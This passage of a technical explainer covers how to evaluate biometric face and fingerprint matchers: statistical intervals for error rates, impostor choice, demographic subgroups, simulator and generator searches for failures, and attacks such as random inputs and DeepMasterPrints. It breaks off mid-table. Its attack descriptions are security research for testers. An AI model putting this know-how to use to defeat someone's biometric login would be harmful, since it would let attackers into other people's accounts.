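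Dai and colleagues measured the effect on IJB-C, a public collection of photos of 3,531 people. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, its 15.6 million non-mated comparisons were equivalent to about 1.21 million independent ones. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.0005. With the same correlation, the 30,135 pairs would be equivalent to roughly 24,000 independent ones, a smaller proportional loss because each person appears in fewer pairs. These figures come from one matcher on one collection, and the loss could be much larger in a group of volunteers that includes several relatives.

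Resampling by person estimates the uncertainty from the trial itself. One version, the vertex bootstrap, works like this:

1. Draw 246 names at random from the 246 volunteers, putting each name back after drawing it. Some people will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the comparisons between the people drawn. Where someone would meet their own copy, use the trial's overall FMR instead.
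3. Calculate the FMR for this new set.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

If the resampling draws Ben twice, all his false matches count twice, and if it doesn't draw him, they all drop out. The results therefore vary roughly as they would between trials with different volunteers. Resampling individual comparisons instead of volunteers would treat Ben's errors as independent and make the interval too narrow.

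ISO/IEC describes a different procedure, which the FIDO Alliance also uses. It draws people at random, then draws a separate set of enrolments for each of them. This accounts for people whose attempts match many enrolments, but doesn't fully account for enrolments that many people match. Fogliato and colleagues found that a closely similar method gives intervals that are too narrow for false matches. By their formulas, a simpler, related method captures only about a quarter of the variance in a large trial where most of the uncertainty comes from the same people appearing in many comparisons, so its interval is about half as wide as it should be.

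Resampling doesn't help when a trial has no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. For low error rates, Fogliato and colleagues recommend an adjusted Wilson interval, which never sets the effective number of comparisons below half the number of people. With 246 people and no false matches, that minimum gives an upper limit of about 3%, compared with 0.01% from the rule of three. The effective number for IJB-C was nearly 700 times the minimum, so 3% is probably far too pessimistic, but a trial without errors provides no evidence of how strongly its errors would cluster.

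Repeated attempts by one person cause a similar problem for false rejections. Suppose 100 people make ten attempts each and the matcher wrongly rejects 30 of the 1,000 attempts. If 30 people fail once each, the variance formula from ISO/IEC gives a 95% interval of 3% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. If three people instead fail all ten times, the interval widens to 3% plus or minus 3.4 points.

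### Who plays the impostor

The choice of non-mated pairs can change the FMR tenfold. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who presented results from RIVTD, said that as a rule of thumb the FMR is about 10 times higher when impostors are of the same sex and race and similar age. Biometric Update reports a similar rise, 11-fold, for RIVR.

Random pairs give a lower rate because few of them are similar. Suppose the volunteers are evenly spread over two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups, which makes 24 combinations. About one random pair in 24 then shares all three characteristics. If such pairs have an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and all other pairs 1 in 16,000, the average over random pairs is about 1 in 10,000.

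ISO/IEC allows testers to limit impostors to the same demographic group as the person they are compared with but doesn't require it, so two reports can both follow the standard and give very different error rates for the same matcher. In one analysis of mugshots, NIST compared only people of the same sex and race, with about 3 million non-mated pairs for each group, but didn't take age into account.

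The right pairing depends on the likely impostor. Someone who finds a phone on a train is effectively a random stranger, while someone using a stolen passport has probably chosen one with a similar photo. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) argues that similarity in race and gender alone usually doesn't raise one-to-one FMRs to unacceptable levels. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on the starting FMR, because a tenfold rise could be from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

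A look-alike test pairs each volunteer with the most similar stranger in a pool, so its result depends on the size of the pool. If an impostor has 500 documents stolen from similar strangers, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, the chance that at least one works is 39%. Picking the look-alikes with the matcher under test gives the worst case, while picking them by eye is closer to what a thief without the software could do. Identical twins usually need a separate test because the FIDO Alliance recommends leaving them out of the volunteer group.

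### How an average hides a failing group

These invented counts come from a fingerprint trial with one attempt per person:

| Volunteers | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy fingertips | 950 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Worn fingertips | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |

A buyer who tolerates 3% would approve this reader, although it rejects one in five people with worn fingertips.

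If a reader fails for 10 of 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 11% to 33%, so 50 people are enough to reveal a problem this serious. Showing that a reader works well for a group takes more people. By the rule of three, if it fails for none of 50 people, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 people without a failure.

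False matches within a group are harder still to measure. Fifty people make only 1,225 pairs, so a test with no false matches can only show that the FMR is below about 1 in 400. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 246 people in every group, even if the pairs are treated as independent. For the 24 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, that is 5,904 people, more than three times as many as took part in RIVTD. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional check of demographic groups with at least about 50 people in each, but it covers only false rejections. For false matches, a buyer will usually have to rely on tests that use large collections of stored images.

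### Why a threshold can miss its target

A vendor usually chooses the threshold using its own collection of pictures, then states the FMR it expects. RIVTD tested how well this works with a target FMR of 1 in 10,000. To allow for some variation between collections, the testers decided that a system tested with random impostors missed the target only if its FMR was at least three times the target or at most a third of it. The table shows Biometric Update's counts for 14 systems.

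| Measured FMR | Random impostors | Similar impostors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the expected range | 4 | 10 |
| Within the expected range | 5 | 2 |
| Below the expected range | 5 | 2 |

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the misses. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the evaluation used over 500,000 non-mated comparisons. A system exactly on target would therefore make about 50 false matches. Even if dependence between the comparisons made them equivalent to only 100,000 independent ones, the expected number of false matches would be 10, and 30 or more would be very unlikely.

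The same threshold can give very different false match rates (FMRs) in different populations because it lies far above most strangers' scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 is 3.72 standard deviations above their average. In a population whose scores are half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only 3.22 standard deviations above the average, and the FMR is about 1 in 1,600, six times the target.

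Despite such a shift, the matcher may tell people in the new population apart just as well. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that non-mated scores were generally higher for African-American than for Caucasian faces, but one of the matchers it tested separated mated from non-mated scores about equally well in both groups. A higher threshold for African-American faces could largely correct that difference. A higher threshold for women would work less well in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), where women in all three ethnic groups had higher non-mated scores and lower mated scores than men, because it would wrongly reject even more women.

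A vendor can also set the threshold too low by using people from its training data. Training lowers the similarity scores between different people in that data, which removes many of the highest non-mated scores. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the threshold for an FMR of one in a million was 0.34 on the full collection and 0.53 on the people who seemed to be absent from the training data.

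When a vendor has no demographic data, Sirotin suggests testing with random impostors and aiming for a false match rate (FMR) ten times lower than the real target, such as 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The lower rate requires a higher match threshold, which will reject more owners. Supporting it also takes 300,000 comparisons without an error, which is about the number of pairs among 775 people.

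### Rare combinations and people who adapt

Suppose a face matcher always fails when a user is in dim light, wears new glasses and has just grown a beard. If each condition affects 5% of attempts independently, all three coincide on average once in 8,000 attempts. A trial with 245 people and ten attempts each has only a 26% chance of including at least one such attempt, and the tester would probably dismiss a single failure as bad luck. A service with a million logins a day would reject about 125 people daily for this reason. To find such cases, a tester has to search for them, for example with a simulator.

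Trials with zero-effort impostors also don't measure how often attackers who adapt to the system would succeed. If the FMR is 1 in 10,000, for example, an attacker with a copy of the matcher and a photo of the owner could compare that photo with 10,000 strangers' faces at home. The attacker would probably find at least one match, and would then need to fool the phone only once.

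## Searching for plausible failures with simulators and image generators

Testers can use software to produce as many pictures as they want of cases that a trial with volunteers might never include, such as someone in dim light with new glasses and a fresh beard. The software is either a 3D face simulator or an image generator. A 3D face simulator builds a head from numbers that set its shape, skin, pose and lighting, then renders a picture of it. An image generator is a neural network that has learned from photographs to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. In both cases, the tester changes the numbers, runs the matcher on the resulting picture and looks for settings that make the matcher fail. Pixel-level attacks search in a similar way, but they change individual pixels rather than features such as the angle of the head.

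### A search in a 3D simulator

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) searched for faces that a matcher fails to recognise from the side. Their simulator combines FLAME, a head model based on 3,800 3D scans, with a separate model of skin texture. Each shape or texture parameter varies the face in one way, such as its width, and can range up to two standard deviations either side of the average. The simulator renders each imaginary person once from the front and once in profile, with the same shape and texture, so a similarity score below the threshold is a false non-match.

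The search repeats these steps:

1. Draw several sets of parameters from a normal distribution, called the policy, which is centred on the current guess μ and has a fixed variance of 0.05 for each parameter.
2. Render a pair of pictures for each set and have the matcher score it.
3. Stop if any pair scores below the threshold.
4. Otherwise, give each set a reward that is higher the closer the matcher came to failing. Move μ towards the sets that earned more than a baseline and away from those that earned less.

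The update rule is REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For this policy it works out as:

new μ = μ + step size × average of [(reward − baseline) × (proposal − μ) / 0.05]

Suppose there is one parameter, μ is 0, and the policy proposes 0.2 and −0.2. The matcher gives the two pairs similarity scores of 0.45 and 0.55. If the reward is minus the similarity and the baseline is −0.50, the rewards are 0.05 above and 0.05 below the baseline. The bracket equals 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.2 for both, so a step size of 0.5 moves μ to 0.1, towards the face that was harder to match.

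Ruiz and colleagues define the reward as the negative of the loss, which measures the matcher's error. Taken literally, that would lead the search to faces the matcher handles easily. Their description and results make sense only if the reward rises with the loss.

The method needs scores but no gradients, so it also works with a simulator that can't be differentiated and a commercial matcher that returns only scores. To look for false matches, a tester could instead render two different people and reward high similarity. The tester would have to set a minimum difference between the two faces, or the search would make them almost identical.

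### Growing one failure into a region

A single failing face is of little use to a buyer, because no real person will have exactly those parameters. Ruiz and colleagues therefore test whether similar faces fail too. They lay a grid over the parameters and test the neighbours of the failing point. If the matcher fails on a neighbour, the software adds that point to the failure region and tests its neighbours as well. The search stops when no untested points border the region.

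This works well with two parameters, where each point has four neighbours. With 62 parameters, each point has 124 neighbours, and even three values per parameter would make about 4 × 10²⁹ grid points. A tester would have to choose a few parameters to vary and hold the rest fixed, and would therefore find only a slice of the full region.

Ruiz and colleagues tried the procedure with one shape and one texture parameter, comparing a frontal face with an open-jawed profile. Only one of their networks had a failure region in that two-parameter slice, although the others had been trained on the same photos. A failure region found in one product is therefore little evidence of where another will fail.

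### A control with weakened networks

To check that the simulator can reveal a real weakness, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created one. They trained one network on about 491,000 photos, a second without the photos of faces turned more than about 45 degrees to one side, and a third without those turned that far to the other side. They rendered 25 imaginary people at different angles and compared the networks' similarity scores.

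| Training photos removed | Loss of similarity, full profile on side A | Loss, frontal | Loss, full profile on side B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces turned to side A | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Faces turned to side B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Each network lost most on the side missing from its training, so the simulator revealed the planted weakness. It also showed a loss of 0.10 on side B for the network trained on plenty of such faces. A tester who didn't know how that network was trained might have reported two weaknesses.

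The control covers only head angle, which Ruiz and colleagues chose because software can measure it in real photos and it means the same thing in a simulator. They describe checking simulated failures against real data as the hardest part of this research, and they have no such check for face shape or skin texture.

### How much better than random faces?

In the main experiment, the search varied 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The matcher, which was 99.1% accurate on a standard set of real photos, recognised 99 of 100 random imaginary people. Ruiz and colleagues ran the search 100 times and found a failure in 64 runs, which they report as 36% accuracy.

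These two percentages aren't comparable because each search run had up to 200 rounds to find a failure, while each random face was a single try. If 1% of random faces fail, 200 of them would include at least one failure about 87% of the time, which is better than the search did. If the true rate is 0.1%, that chance is only 18%. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from one failure in 100 random faces.

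A larger experiment used 62 parameters, adding more for shape and texture and two for head angle. For one matcher, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 rounds, while uniform random sampling found one in 1,000. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the search was about four times as efficient. But a single random failure is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the search could be 160 times as efficient as random sampling or slightly worse. The estimated efficiency would also be lower if each round tested several faces, as the published algorithm allows.

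They also tried random sampling from a wide normal distribution, and random optimisation, a simpler search that proposes random steps. The table gives the number of failures.

| Matcher | Uniform sampling, per 1,000 faces | Normal sampling, per 1,000 faces | Random optimisation, per 100 runs | Policy search, per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
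| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

The policy search clearly beat random optimisation. But at the failure rates in the normal sampling column, about 75%, 55%, 99% and 33% of runs of 200 faces would include at least one failure, which is better than the policy search for three of the four matchers. Normal sampling had an advantage, because extreme faces are harder to match and about a third of its values for each parameter would fall outside the permitted range unless the software clipped them. Even so, a tester should try plain sampling with the same number of faces before using a more complex search.

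The search found failures in all four matchers, including one that made no errors on 1,000 uniformly sampled faces. Many of the failing faces had a long nose or a tucked jaw, features that are hard to see from the front but obvious from the side. Testers can look for these features in real people.

### Editing photographs through a generator

Faces from a 3D simulator look artificial, so other researchers edit realistic pictures with an image generator. How plausible the results are depends on how much freedom the search has.

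In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to impersonate people by editing face photos with StarGAN, a generator that can change one attribute of a face, such as hair colour. When they adjusted only the strength of the change, the edited face matched the target 0.08% of the time on one matcher, which was no better than chance at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers. When they instead blended the original and edited faces inside the generator, with a separate weight for every entry in one internal layer, the success rate rose to 100%.

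The edited attribute was the same in both cases, so the extra freedom must explain the difference. Someone who dyes their hair can't choose thousands of blending weights, so the 0.08% figure is much closer to the effect of a real change of hair colour. The 100% figure describes computed images that an attacker would have to inject behind the camera. When computed on one of the researchers' own matchers, these attack images fooled the commercial service Face++ 67.7% of the time at the same FMR, compared with 37.2% for an established pixel attack.

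Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, allowed far less freedom. They edited faces made by StyleGAN, a widely used generator, along only five directions in its latent space: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each direction had a budget εᵢ, and the changes δᵢ had to satisfy:

(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

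An edit that uses the whole budget for eyeglasses can't also change the smile. A search that can change only five numbers has little ability to hide a pixel pattern in the picture.

For each of 5,000 faces, the researchers searched for an edit that would make the matcher prefer someone else in a database of 100,000 imaginary people. ArcFace still chose the right person for 84.9% of the faces, and two versions of FaceNet for 76.9% and 71.0%. All three were most sensitive to eyeglasses. This is a one-to-many search, so a login would have different error rates. Accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70% as the database grew from 5,000 people to a million.

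A second search method looked for the smallest edit that would fool each matcher. It found one for every face, but for ArcFace only three of the 5,000 edits were within the budget. The main search had defeated ArcFace on about 750 faces within the same budget, so an auditor who had run only the second method would have wrongly called ArcFace almost perfectly robust.

Most newer work uses diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. *DiffAttack* (2026) leaves the large generator unchanged and trains small add-on layers that steer the image towards a different identity. *Adv-TGD* edits only the parts of the face that matter most to matchers, and uses text descriptions written by a language model to guide the edits. Much of this work is meant to protect privacy. *Flux-Guard* (2026), for example, reviews several methods for altering a photo so that face recognition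 can't identify the person.

People who want to hide from a matcher need a picture that looks natural, even if no camera could have taken it. DiffPrivate, the attack that JPEG compression weakened, uses a diffusion model. Shapira and colleagues found that its changes extend to about twice the spatial frequency of those made by BoundStyle, which uses StyleGAN. A tester looking for ordinary failures should therefore compress or slightly blur each failing picture and run the matcher again. If the failure disappears, fine pixel noise probably caused it.

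### Proofs about edits

As with pixel changes, some researchers try to prove that no edit within a range can cause a failure. Pérez and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, adding random noise to the five attributes instead of the pixels and averaging the matcher's answers. The averaged answer can't change as long as:

√[(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ₅/σ₅)²] ≤ ½ × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σᵢ is the strength of the noise on attribute i, p_A and p_B are the average probabilities of the most likely and second most likely person, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p_A is 84% and p_B is 16%, the right-hand side is about 1. If the noise on each attribute were as strong as its edit budget, a value of 1 would be just enough to cover every permitted edit.

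Few faces in the experiment had such a guarantee. Pérez and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks could fool the matchers, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that an attack would succeed. A guarantee also applies only to pictures that StyleGAN can make, and only to the averaged system, which has to generate many versions of a face for each decision.

*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of proof. Its method, AuditAI, starts with a range for a number in the latent code, such as the one for head angle, and works out the range of possible outputs layer by layer. For example, if a network computes 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the result lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If any positive result means "wearing glasses", the network is certain to give that answer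 for the whole range.

AuditAI's only face task was detecting glasses, so its results provide no evidence about recognising people. It failed to rule out errors for about 1% of pictures over the smallest range of head angles tested, and for about 48% over a range four times as wide. The network being audited must also share part of its structure with the generator, so an auditor can't apply the method to a finished product. A proof about such edits doesn't rule out pixel attacks either. In a test with pictures of towers, 96 of 1,000 certified images were still vulnerable to them.

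### Synthetic test sets

Generators can also replace volunteers in an ordinary test. The tester generates images of many imaginary people, varies one condition at a time and measures error rates. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated matched faces that differed mainly in apparent race and gender, then changed the pose, lighting, expression or age of each. In collections of real photos, one group may have worse lighting than another, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in error rates. With matched faces, the tester can much more confidently attribute the difference to the matcher. The three matchers they tested made the fewest errors on white faces.

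Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, checked whether such a test gives the same results as one with real photos. They started from Multi-PIE, a set of real photos with labelled lighting, expression and pose. They found the latent code that best reproduced each photo, then used these codes to find directions in latent space that separated, for example, neutral from smiling faces. They also used the real photos to set how far to move in each direction, then applied the same changes to 64 imaginary people. The table gives false non-match rates in percent at an FMR of 0.1%, for real and then synthetic pictures.

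| Matcher | Lighting | Expression | Pose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gabor graph (an older method) | 42 / 43 | 46 / 46 | 66 / 67 |
| ArcFace | 11 / 12 | 30 / 25 | 55 / 51 |
| ArcFace, retrained | 8 / 10 | 16 / 44 | 40 / 47 |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5 / 9 | 14 / 50 | 50 / 47 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7 / 8 | 15 / 45 | 26 / 44 |

The results on synthetic and real faces agree well for lighting, but not for expression. In the expression test, Inception-ResNet v1 was the best of these matchers on real faces but the worst on synthetic ones, behind even the older method, so a buyer relying on the synthetic results would have chosen the wrong product.

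Colbois and colleagues think the main cause is that the imaginary people look too much like one another. This raises the threshold needed for an FMR of 0.1%, so more genuine pairs fall below it. Some of the changes in expression may also have been too strong. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) makes a much larger comparison, with 12 synthetic collections, seven real ones and 24 matchers. A tester has to check agreement separately for each condition, whatever the average, because good agreement on lighting didn't extend to expression.

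### Fingerprints

Synthetic fingerprints have a longer history than synthetic faces. SFinGe, a generator from the University of Bologna, draws the ridge pattern of an imaginary finger, then simulates several captures of it with different pressure, skin moisture, distortion and noise. International fingerprint competitions in the 2000s used SFinGe for some of their test sets. PrintsGAN, a newer neural generator, has produced hundreds of thousands of prints, mainly for training matchers.

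These tools let a tester control the conditions and know which captures come from the same finger. A search could therefore vary moisture, pressure and the part of the fingertip that touches a small sensor until a matcher rejects the finger's owner. But almost all published searches of this kind deal with faces. A fingerprint tester would also have to check whether simulated dryness affects a matcher as real dryness does. That depends on the sensor, because an optical reader and an ultrasonic one under a phone screen record the same dry finger differently.

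### Is the edited face still the same person?

If an edit turns Ana's face into someone else's, a matcher is right to reject it, so the rejection isn't a failure. A 3D simulator largely avoids this problem because it can turn a head without changing its shape. Image generators don't separate attributes as cleanly, so making someone look older may also change their nose.

Researchers often set the limits by eye, as Pérez and colleagues did for their five attributes. Shapira and colleagues tested their limits on 181 people, who judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. The table compares the participants' answers with the share of edited faces that ArcFace accepted on two photo collections, at a lenient FMR of 1%. All figures are percentages.

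| Size of BoundStyle edit | People judging correctly | ArcFace, LFW photos | ArcFace, VGG-Face photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 85 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| 1.0 | 64.8 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
| 1.5 | 57.3 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| 2.0 | 48.2 | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| 3.0 | 33.2 | 45.0 | 34.4 |

ArcFace did better than people in every row. After the largest edit, people answered two thirds of the time that the pictures showed someone else, so many of ArcFace's rejections there may not be errors. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest edits as stress tests, not realistic situations. BoundStyle's edits also worked well on matchers other than the one used to compute them, which Shapira and colleagues take as a sign of a strong attack. We would also expect this if the edits had changed who the person looks like.

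People make mistakes with unaltered photos too, so a tester has to allow for that. Suppose people answer "same" for 85% of unedited pairs of one person and, to invent a figure, for 15% of pairs of different people. If a share s of the edited faces still show the original person, the expected share of "same" answers is:

0.85 × s + 0.15 × (1 − s)

Setting this equal to 64.8% gives an s of about 71% for the smallest edit, and setting it equal to 33.2% gives about 26% for the largest. The true values of s may be higher, because ageing or a new pose can make someone harder to recognise without making them a different person.

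Judging every pair individually and discarding the doubtful ones is better. Liang and colleagues collected nine judgements for each of 48,000 pairs, dropped the two highest and two lowest, and averaged the other five. They used this average, rather than what the generator was meant to produce, to decide whether a pair counted as the same person. The judgements mostly matched what was intended, but they differed for a significant number of pictures. The judges might still have relied on the wrong cues, such as an identical hairstyle in two pictures.

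### Could the picture occur?

A face can be within the normal range on every measurement and still be practically impossible. If 30 shape and texture parameters vary independently and follow normal distributions, about 32% of people are more than one standard deviation from the average on any given parameter. Only about one person in 10¹⁵ would be that far out on all 30, so we wouldn't expect to find anyone like that on Earth. The search by Ruiz and colleagues allowed two standard deviations on each parameter, and many of its unsuccessful runs ended at the edge of the range. A tester should therefore limit how unusual the whole combination is, as well as limiting each parameter.

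Human judges can spot pictures that don't look real. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was fake. For small changes to the latent code, people were right about half the time, about what guessing would give. For the largest changes they were right more than 70% of the time, so the researchers recommend leaving results for that range out of the audit report. A similar study with faces would give a tester a sensible limit for a search.

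But judges can't tell how often the condition shown in a picture occurs. A picture of a man in profile with his mouth wide open looks real, though hardly anyone unlocks a phone that way. To find out how often a condition occurs, the tester needs a sample of ordinary login attempts.

### Would the real product fail?

Only real captures can show whether a product fails on real faces like the simulated one. Nobody will match the simulated face exactly, as Ruiz and colleagues point out, so the tester has to describe the failure in terms that fit real people, such as "tucked jaw, head turned far to one side". The tester should write this description before any volunteers arrive, or they may be tempted to adjust it to fit the results.

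The tester then recruits people who fit the description and others who don't, enrols everyone, and has each person try the product both facing the camera and with their head turned. Comparing all four combinations shows whether the jaw matters or the product fails on anyone's profile. Volunteers should use the whole product, because its quality check may reject a profile before it reaches the matcher, in which case improving the matcher wouldn't let the owner in.

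Such a trial can be small if the simulator predicts a high failure rate. Suppose it predicts that the matcher fails on 80% of these faces. If ten suitable volunteers each make one attempt and the matcher never fails, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 26%, so the prediction is wrong. Confirming that a rare failure is slightly more common than average would take hundreds of people.

### From failures found to an error rate

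A search goes where failures are, so the share of its tries that fail is not an error rate. What a failure region adds to the overall error rate is:

probability that an ordinary attempt falls in the region × failure rate inside it

If one attempt in 2,000 falls in the region and the matcher fails on 80% of those, the region adds 1/2,000 × 80% = 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This figure doesn't depend on how many times the search visited the region.

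A tester who draws test pictures from a known distribution can correct for it by weighting each result:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ)

N is the number of pictures, p(xᵢ) is how likely picture i is in ordinary use, q(xᵢ) is how likely the tester was to select it, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if picture i causes an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester deliberately takes 500 of 1,000 pictures from the region above.

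| Pictures | Number | Failures | Weight of each | Weighted failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the region | 500 | 400 | 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Outside the region | 500 | 5 | 0.9995 / 0.5 = 1.999 | 10.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 405 | | 10.4 |

The raw failure rate is 40.5%, but the estimate for ordinary use is 10.4 / 1,000, or about 1.04%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the five failures outside the region.

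Results from the search are a poor basis for this calculation, because the search keeps changing which pictures it draws and stops as soon as it finds a failure. The tester should use the search only to find and define the region, then draw new pictures from that region. Adding up the contributions of several non-overlapping regions gives a lower limit on the error rate, since the search may have missed others.

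The probability that an ordinary attempt falls inside the region is usually the least certain estimate. If 5 of 10,000 ordinary attempts do, the estimate is one in 2,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 6,200 to one in 860. Even if the 80% failure rate is exact, the region could then contribute anywhere from 0.013 to 0.093 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

A failure region that contributes little to the average error can still be a serious fault. If the region consists of people with a certain jaw shape, about 500 of a service's million users fall in it, and each is rejected four times out of five. Weighting by how often a condition occurs also does not apply to attackers, who can choose the condition, for example by bringing a lamp.

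## Inputs built to match many people at once

An attacker who can send data to the matcher can submit an input that no face or finger would produce. A low false match rate (FMR) offers little protection against such inputs, because testers measure the rate on captures of real people.

Let m(x) be the share of enrolled users that an input x would match. What an attacker achieves then depends on how they pick x:

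A stranger's own face or finger: the average of m(x) over real captures, which is the FMR

A random guess: the average of m(x) over all possible inputs

A deliberate search: the largest m(x) that the attacker can find

If a ridge pattern matches 20% of users but no volunteer has a finger like it, the pattern does not affect the measured false match rate (FMR).

### Random inputs

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied attackers who guess at random. They call the set of inputs that a system accepts for one user the acceptance region. If an attacker picks uniformly at random from all the inputs the system allows, the chance of success equals the fraction of those inputs that fall in the region.

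Suppose a system reduces each capture to a single number between 0 and 1. The owner's captures all give numbers below 0.5, and everyone else's give numbers above it. A rule that accepts anything below 0.5 makes no errors in a trial with real people, yet it accepts a random number half the time.

When each capture is represented by more numbers, real captures fill a much smaller fraction of the space of possible values. If the owner's values cover half the range of each of 512 numbers, they occupy about one part in 10¹⁵⁴ of the space. A random input would almost never land in a region that fitted tightly around them. But training does not require a tight fit, because it penalises only mistakes on captures of the owner and of other people. Most of the space contains neither, so the classifier can accept or reject inputs there without penalty.

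To measure the effect on faces, Zhao and colleagues used FaceNet to turn photos of 100 people into embeddings of 512 numbers. They trained a separate classifier for each person to tell that person's embeddings from everyone else's. They set the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, then submitted a million lists of random numbers and, separately, 100,000 images of random coloured pixels. The table gives the percentage accepted before and after they added a defence.

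| Classifier | Other people's faces | Random lists | Random images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 5.0 → 7.5 | 15 → 11 | 12 → 0 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 4.0 → 4.0 | 1 → 1 | 9 → 0 |
| Random forest (votes of 100 decision trees) | 3.0 → 3.0 | 78 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Neural network | 9.5 → 7.0 | 10 → 4 | 10 → 3 |

The random forest had a false match rate of 3% but accepted 78% of random lists, so a guesser would need 1.3 attempts on average. An attacker has to insert the list after the network that computes embeddings to use this weakness. The forest accepted only 2% of the random images, which go through that network.

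The random images all mapped to a very small part of the embedding space. A user's classifier therefore probably accepts nearly all such images or nearly none, so an attacker who fails with one would gain little by trying another.

The defence adds invented examples to the training data and labels them as inputs to reject. Some are random lists whose values mostly lie far from the owner's, and others are embeddings of random images. This did not measurably worsen the random forest's performance, but it raised the flat-boundary classifier's FMR from 5% to 7.5%. The false rejection rate rose by the same amount because the threshold is set to keep the two rates equal. The flat-boundary classifier still accepted 11% of random lists.

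Zhao and colleagues ran the same experiment on voices, walking patterns and touchscreen swipes, which made 16 combinations of biometric and classifier. Before the defence, nine accepted random lists more often than they accepted other people's captures. Zhao and colleagues write that the defence reversed this in every case, but their table shows two exceptions, both with the flat-boundary classifier.

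The 78% does not apply to a matcher that compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, as ArcFace does. In a test on invented data, a cosine matcher accepted almost no random lists, though it made more errors on ordinary inputs than the classifiers did. It accepted so few because two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Fewer than one pair in a billion would reach ArcFace's threshold of 0.28. Random numbers are far less likely to match than a stranger's face, so an attacker would have to search for a better input.

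### Fingerprints that match many fingers

A MasterPrint is a fingerprint, real or synthetic, that matches many other people's. The researchers who introduced the idea counted a print as a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the others in a sample. According to Lab Manager's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, they found just one among 800 full prints.

In *MasterPrint*, Roy, Memon and Ross studied phones with small fingerprint sensors. These phones store several partial prints of each finger and accept a match with any of them. A small patch of skin contains few minutiae, so partial prints from different people are more likely to match by chance than full prints are. Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) reprints the main findings. In one example, at a false match rate of 0.1%, a MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the stored partial prints but 10.6% of the people,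 because each person had 12 stored partial prints.

The first synthetic MasterPrints came from a simple search. The researchers started with the real prints that matched most widely, changed the minutiae a little at a time, and kept the changes that increased the number of fingers matched. This produces a list of minutiae rather than a picture, so it gives an attacker nothing to put on a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, searched for whole images instead:

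1. Train an image generator on real fingerprints, so that any list of 100 numbers produces a picture of a print.
2. Generate pictures from several lists, and count how many people in a training collection each one matches. A match with any of a person's 12 partial prints counts.
3. Draw new lists near the most successful ones, and repeat.

The last step uses an evolutionary algorithm that also learns which of the 100 numbers should change together. Like the simulator search for failing faces, the method needs no gradients, but it rewards inputs for the number of people they match.

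The table shows the percentage of people matched by a single print in one attempt. The second column is the percentage an ordinary stranger's print would match if its 12 chances per person were independent. The search used VeriFinger and half of the collection for training, and the last three columns are for the 360 people in the other half.

| FMR | Ordinary print | VeriFinger, training people | VeriFinger, new people | Innovatrics, new people | Bozorth3, new people |
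| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
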